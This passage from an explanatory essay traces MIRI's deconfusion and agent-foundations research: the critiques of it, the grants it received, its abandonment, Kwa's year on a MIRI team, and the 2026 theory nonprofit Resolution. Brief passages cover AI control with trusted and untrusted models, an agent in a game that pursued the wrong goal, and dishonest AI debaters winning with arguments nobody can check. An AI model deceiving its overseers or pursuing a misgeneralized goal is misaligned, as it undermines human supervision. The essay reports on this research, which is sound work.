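Demski did not think the description fit him. He thought rationality was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, but that this mattered little to the case for MIRI's research. Biologists want a theory of evolution even though they can't calculate an organism's fitness from a simple formula.

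Ngo accepted that the essay had been unclear and restated the objection. Fitness is a useful concept, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, and the same may be true of perfect rationality. If so, researchers should study how intelligence works in practice instead of asking what it would be like in the limit. Demski had some sympathy with this but thought logical induction was already a step in that direction, because it describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve.

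Vanessa Kosoy defended abstract theory more strongly. Kosoy compared it to complexity theory, which helps programmers see what kind of solution to expect, though it doesn't tell them the best way to solve a problem. Engineers can design an airplane without particle physics, but what they need to know to make it safe depends on what might go wrong. If the fuel might explode, they need chemistry. Kosoy argued that the danger from AI comes from a very general feature of optimization, which is that a system pursuing an imperfect measure of what people want can end up far from what they actually want. In that case, a general theory would address the source of the danger, even if many levels separate the theory from the finished system. Kosoy agreed that developers would need more specific knowledge too.

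In a comment on Rice's post, Ngo was "very excited about conceptual and deconfusion work in general", but wanted HRAD researchers to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

In a later comment, Ngo said he had changed position dramatically over several years and endorsed something very close to rationality realism. He now thinks people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He couldn't say exactly how close the two positions were without rereading the 2018 essay, and had no full explanation for the change when asked.

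This change removes a prominent critic of the idea that a theory of intelligence exists, but it doesn't address Shah's objection. People could find such a theory and still be unable to use it in time. Shah wrote in 2020 that learning that rationality had a theory comparable to evolution would significantly change his views, but not his view on whether more work at MIRI was more valuable than the alternatives.

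### Conceptual work on real systems

Shah's objection leaves room for a lot of conceptual research. He was optimistic about work that deals directly with the safety of machine learning systems, because it doesn't need a hierarchy of abstractions. Even an imprecise concept may be enough if it applies to the system itself. Shah counted Soares's "just unplug it" example as only one level away because it is directly about AGI safety, and he was glad someone had cleared it up.

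Shah was also more optimistic about Kosoy's plans to prove or support guarantees for particular algorithms, because they are about the AI system people eventually build. Kosoy replied that HRAD could contribute to these plans. For example, a user and an AI see the world from different positions, and Kosoy thought a theory of counterfactuals would help translate the user's knowledge into terms that apply from the AI's position. If Kosoy is right, some of MIRI's questions are more relevant to real systems than they seem.

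This brings Shah close to Shimi's purpose-driven account of deconfusion. A definition of myopia that helps developers train a particular system would satisfy both. But Shimi also counts curiosity as a purpose, while Shah wants the work to be close to the systems people are building. Shah's objection therefore damages Soares's long chain much more than it damages deconfusion in Shimi's sense.

Shah has continued to favor work on existing systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that he co-wrote, cites research on controlling AI agents and on using language models to explain neurons in other language models. In December 2025, he described his approach to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Under this approach, researchers look at what is going wrong now, forecast what might go wrong with the next few models,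 and use fairly ordinary machine learning research to address it. According to *rohin shah on agi safety*, a LessWrong post about the interview, his team usually plans for three months to five years ahead.

Shah said the outside research most useful to Google DeepMind was the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a safety organization. AI control is meant to prevent harm even if a model has bad intentions. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but Shah valued Redwood's distinction between trusted and untrusted models and its framework for evaluating how well monitoring works. He expects that, in the medium term, Google DeepMind will probably use arguments of this kind to show that its Gemini models are safe from misalignment when the company uses them internally. Redwood's clearer concepts did influence a major AI developer, and they were about monitoring real models from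 the start.

Even directly relevant ideas can be hard to put into practice. Shah estimated that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speaking many languages and responding quickly, and a change meant to improve safety can have unexpected effects on the others. He advised people outside AI companies to explain exactly what a company should do and why doing it won't interfere with the company's other goals. Proposals based on MIRI's theories would need the same explanation, and changing how models are trained would be a much larger change than adding a new way to monitor them.

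Much of the disagreement may be about how dangerous today's methods are. In 2020, Demski and Shah both doubted that a theory of rationality would be ready in time to affect real AI systems. Demski was even more pessimistic about succeeding without one, so he worked as though there would be time. Shah told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible, but that he has seen no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default. MIRI later came to share Shah's doubts about timing, though not his relative optimism about ordinary alignment research. It has since moved away from agent foundations, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes its explanation that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time.

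## How success has been defined and judged

Researchers have never agreed on how to tell whether deconfusion has worked. In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares wrote that people would have to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. He said MIRI had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not describe them.

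Soares recognized that a clarified idea tends to sound obvious afterwards. Trivial remarks also sound obvious, so a reader has to know what people were confused about beforehand to tell the two apart. Soares apologized for explaining that earlier confusion badly in his own academic papers.

By Shimi's more practical test, a concept is clear enough if it makes the application easier. Shimi argued that this makes deconfusion easier to prove wrong than most formal fundamental research, because it turns vague intuitions into something people can try to use. Shimi's own account of deconfusion, originally titled "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'", did not meet this test. After talking with Soares, Shimi agreed that it had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do.

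The test works well when the application is specific. If developers need a definition of myopia to train a system, they can check whether a proposed definition helps. But Shimi also accepts curiosity as an application, and then the only measure may be the researcher's satisfaction.

### Whether a clear concept must be formal

One LessWrong user proposed a stricter test to Shimi, arguing that anyone who has truly stopped being confused about a concept should be able to formalize it without much further effort, and that failing to do so is a warning sign. Shimi replied that the need for a formal definition depends on the application. Programmers need one to build a concept into a program, but alignment researchers have made good use of ideas such as deception and myopia without one.

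A formal definition can also fail to fully capture the idea behind it. The user had offered three examples of formal work. Shimi thought only one, Wentworth's work on abstraction, had a reputation for completely clarifying its concept. Turner's definition of power-seeking was promising, but people could not yet apply it clearly to every intermediate aim that is useful for almost any final goal.

The user then narrowed the claim, saying that a complete clarification will allow a natural formal version, and that writing one lets researchers check their own understanding even if the resulting program does nothing useful. Shimi agreed, but maintained that incomplete clarification is often enough, especially in a field as young as alignment. Formalization is therefore a reasonable test of whether a concept is fully clear, but work that fails this test can still be useful.

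Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) warns about what happens when researchers forget this. One trap is to rush to an improvised mathematical definition and then study the definition instead of the original idea. Shimi had done this with goal-directedness, roughly the property of acting as if in pursuit of a goal, until Wentworth pointed it out. Shimi had also written a post arguing that research on goal-directedness did not need to look at applications, but later decided this was wrong.

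The other trap is to judge the result by the standards of mathematics, such as complexity, elegance and generality. An elegant model that leaves out a crucial part of the concept is worse than a messy one that includes it. In Shimi's experience, most deconfusion needs only basic mathematics, such as graphs and probability distributions. A possible exception is Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that uses more advanced mathematics. Shimi thought people trained in philosophy or social science probably needed the opposite advice, and encouraged them to build more mathematical models.

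Wentworth's remedy is to formalize a concept for one application at a time and then try to unify the results. He expects to need at least three applications to clarify a concept well, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. He looks for applications that feel as different from each other as possible. This makes Shimi's test harder to pass by accident, since a definition invented for one purpose may fail for another.

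### MIRI's list and a stronger case

In 2018, MIRI listed the conceptual progress to which it had contributed. The list included:

- the understanding that AI accidents are an important risk
- the argument that an aligned AI is possible at least in theory, because an agent will by default want to keep the goals it has
- early statements of problems such as corrigibility, which concerns how to build a system that lets people correct it
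- timeless decision theory and its successors, which are theories of rational choice
- logical induction
- a result on how programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other

Soares said that this was a history of success "according to me, at least". The first item has had the widest influence, but it concerns why alignment matters rather than how to achieve it. The more technical items meet Soares's standard, since people can now state things they previously could not, but nothing on the list is a change to how anyone builds AI systems. Soares was modest even about logical induction, which he thought gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics.

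*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that Shimi counts as deconfusion, has a better claim to have passed a practical test. It distinguishes the training objective from the objective a trained system pursues, which let researchers look for systems in which the two differ. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided obstacles, so it had kept its skills while pursuing the wrong goal.

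Researchers might have run such experiments without the 2019 paper, since machine learning already had a large literature on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. But the new distinction helped them separate a loss of skill from a wrong goal. The distinction was also about trained systems from the start, and Shah's objection doesn't rule out conceptual work of that kind.

### What funders thought

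MIRI could not rely on ordinary peer review to show that its work was good. Shimi observed in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) that machine learning conferences almost never publish conceptual work on alignment. The most thorough outside evaluation of MIRI's work came from a funder.

Open Philanthropy arranged the outside reviews that influenced Dewey because it found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate. The reviews covered work from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations". MIRI (2016) described this as the largest grant it had received to date.

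According to a summary of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), Open Philanthropy's technical advisors agreed that agent foundations research was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still made a grant to MIRI, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem and because MIRI's research might improve. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are based on deep learning, which is the situation the advisors had in mind.

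In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes one reason for the increase, a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered them outstanding.

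In 2016, Open Philanthropy doubted both the value of MIRI's approach and its own ability to judge the technical quality of the work. A good review of one paper mainly addresses the second doubt, because an excellent paper can still have little effect on the safety of AI systems. When Open Philanthropy later made a larger grant of $2,652,500 over two years, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

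### MIRI's own verdict

MIRI's most ambitious attempt at deconfusion was the research it began in 2017 and mostly kept private. The staff built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. In 2018 Soares wrote that none of them expected this research "to die soon". Some hoped it would eventually give them a way to tackle every basic alignment problem.

In December 2020, Soares announced that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong or just too difficult. The reversal is also evidence about Soares's way of judging progress, because he had said the new research gave clearer guideposts than agent foundations did, yet experienced researchers relying on them had expected much more than they got.

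Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said in a 2022 online discussion that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to become their focus. He added that the research had produced results, but too slowly for them to think it was on the critical path to human survival. Neither of them had reviewed his comments. Some MIRI researchers were still working on the older programs.

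MIRI announced in January 2024 that it was changing its strategy and would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which could also buy time for technical research. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The announcement included a dissenting view that research remained MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

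### Too slow or mistaken

In a 2021 exchange with Shimi, Bensinger said that shorter timelines were the biggest reason MIRI had moved beyond agent foundations. That reason does not show that the idea was wrong. MIRI still thought further progress would be useful, but that there might not be time to finish the core work. Shimi agreed that time was the main problem.

Bensinger also restated why the work had seemed necessary. When MIRI tried to sketch how to align an AGI, it immediately ran into problems with self-reference and with reasoning about counterfactuals (what would happen if one acted differently). He compared this to being confused about whether a computer could play chess at all. Resolving that confusion would not produce a good chess program, but anyone who still had it would struggle to design one.

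Progress may also be slow even if the approach is sound, because conceptual research is so serial. In the worst case, according to *A note about differential technological development*, it needs a new generation of researchers who have grown up with a half-finished version of the theory. But if supporters expect slow progress, it can't count against them, so they need some other sign that the research is on the right path.

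The distinction matters most for deciding what to do next. If deconfusion was only too slow, a pause in AI development or help from AI researchers could still allow it to succeed, but more time would not help if there is no simple theory of agency to find. The result for MIRI's original plan was the same in both cases, because the plan required the understanding to reach developers before AGI arrived.

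### Kwa's year at MIRI

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes Kwa's work with a small MIRI team from September 2022 to September 2023, at first full time. Three teammates contributed to the account. The team set out to study the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its alignment does not. One teammate, Peter Barnett, recalled that they had hoped to write something like *Risks from Learned Optimization* on the subject. They later turned to idealized forms of goal-directed thinking.

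For most of the year, they would take up a problem, find that it was intractable or not what they wanted, and abandon it after a few days to a few months. Kwa thought they learned very little from these failures. They had too few concrete problems and a "severe lack of feedback loops", so they seldom found out whether they were getting closer to anything useful.

Kwa's teammates were more positive about the experience but not about the results. Jeremy Gillen had learned more in about six months than in any other part of his life, yet called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Barnett was disappointed by the lack of progress but felt much more able to see why proposals would fail. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a research direction he had started around June. He pointed out that one person may understand an informal problem well enough to work on it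 but be unable to pass that understanding on to others. That would make it harder for others to learn the results, as Soares hopes they will.

Gillen's example shows what day-to-day deconfusion work can look like. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He gave the agent a world model made of linked variables, so that it could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave the goal unchanged. Barnett noticed that this agent apparently could not plan to gather evidence. To fix that, the agent had to model its own future planning, which led the team back to problems that had motivated logical induction and other MIRI work. Gillen came to understand and respect that work, but found nothing new to other people.

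The project was a weak test of deconfusion in general. Most of the team had little research experience. Soares met them for about four hours a day in one week out of six, and kept most of his detailed ideas to himself because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. Several team members found it hard to communicate with him. Soares said afterwards that he had been reluctant to give the project much attention and that it was not based on his own hopes. But if deconfusion depends so heavily on a rare mentor, it will be hard to expand.

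### Data or theory

After that year, Kwa doubted that early deconfusion was what alignment research most needed. Even in interpretability, where new concepts might help, Kwa thought researchers might gain more by collecting data. Neuroscientists had told Kwa that a technology for measuring individual neurons would revolutionize their field much more than a theoretical breakthrough would. Researchers can already measure every neuron in an artificial network.

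Kwa also drew an analogy from the history of biology. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out from first principles that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but he got no further. Francis Crick, Rosalind Franklin and James Watson found the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray images of crystals. Kwa suggested that understanding intelligence might be similar, with theory offering an appealing start but most of the progress coming from observation.

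A commenter who had studied neuroscience drew the opposite lesson from it. The commenter argued that the field still understands very little about the brain after a century of increasingly detailed data, because researchers need a theory to know which facts to collect. The commenter had once tried to find out whether the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs the same basic algorithm. Huge numbers of papers described the cortex's structure, but nobody knew which structural differences mattered for the question.

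The same commenter pointed out that theory had guided the search for DNA. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that the hereditary molecule must be stable, like a crystal, but have a structure that doesn't repeat, so that it could carry varied information. Watson and Crick both credited his ideas. Another commenter objected that DNA inside cells is not a crystal, so part of Schrödinger's reasoning may have been wrong even though it was useful.

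Kwa accepted the correction about DNA and agreed that theory helps to direct experiments early in a field. Kwa now thought AI was in an odd position because confusion about agency suggests that the field is young and needs better concepts, but machine learning is already huge and has succeeded mostly through engineering. Engineering may be enough to build AGI, even though alignment still needs theory.

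The DNA story is a case for combining theory with data more closely than MIRI usually did. Schrödinger's idea helped because other scientists had the tools to look for the molecule, and they found its structure nine years later. Kwa's team had no comparable way to check its ideas about advanced agents.

### Resolution and automated research

In 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn, founded Resolution (initially named Sequent), a nonprofit meant to combine theory with experiments. It aims to find principled reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in training will also behave well elsewhere. Resolution doesn't call this deconfusion in its launch post or funding announcement, but it lists agent foundations among its interests and expects to apply some of the deep ideas from that work to existing language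 models.

Its founders write that no existing theory nonprofit has changed how developers do deep learning at the largest scale. They want to do better by having AI systems carry out much of the research, and they see theory as a way to choose which automated projects to pursue. They say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds. Because their proofs will be about simplified models, they still plan to test the conclusions experimentally.

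Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is more than 20 times the size of the three MIRI grants described above combined. It shows what the funder expects but doesn't show that the approach works.

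In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, described what success would look like. The researchers would identify an obstacle to an alignment method, show with a proof or a small experiment that one algorithm fails and another works, and advise AI companies to try the better one on their own systems. This standard is much easier to check than Soares's.

Irving's main example began with an experiment at OpenAI, in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate its mistake, though the honest debater might suspect one. This threatens plans to supervise advanced AI by having AI systems debate each other. Irving said that researchers can easily describe the problem in theory but have no good solution.

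The plan requires AI systems that can do research and someone who can recognize good research. Resolution's founders see more progress on the first requirement. They write that coding agents have improved enough since late 2025 to automate experiments, and that AI has begun to advance mathematical research. Their main example is the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

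Judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run is harder to automate. Researchers learn it through long experience and close mentoring, and the founders think that AI models have less of it than the best human researchers. They expect some mistakes in work that relies on this judgment to be very hard to catch, and they are not confident that automation will succeed in time. They plan to bring experts together and gather data that could help models improve.

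The founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, which is close to what deconfusion requires. They do not apply this to deconfusion, but one inference is that AI systems may help most after people have clarified a concept and can state well-defined problems about it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly expresses the most optimism about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and proposes using that research to help automate conceptual work safely.

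The old dispute about formalization now has practical consequences, because once researchers have stated a concept mathematically, AI systems can prove theorems about it and computers can check the proofs. But Shimi warned that a correct theorem may still be about the wrong definition. If the founders are right about the models' weaker judgment, the models may not reliably detect this mistake.
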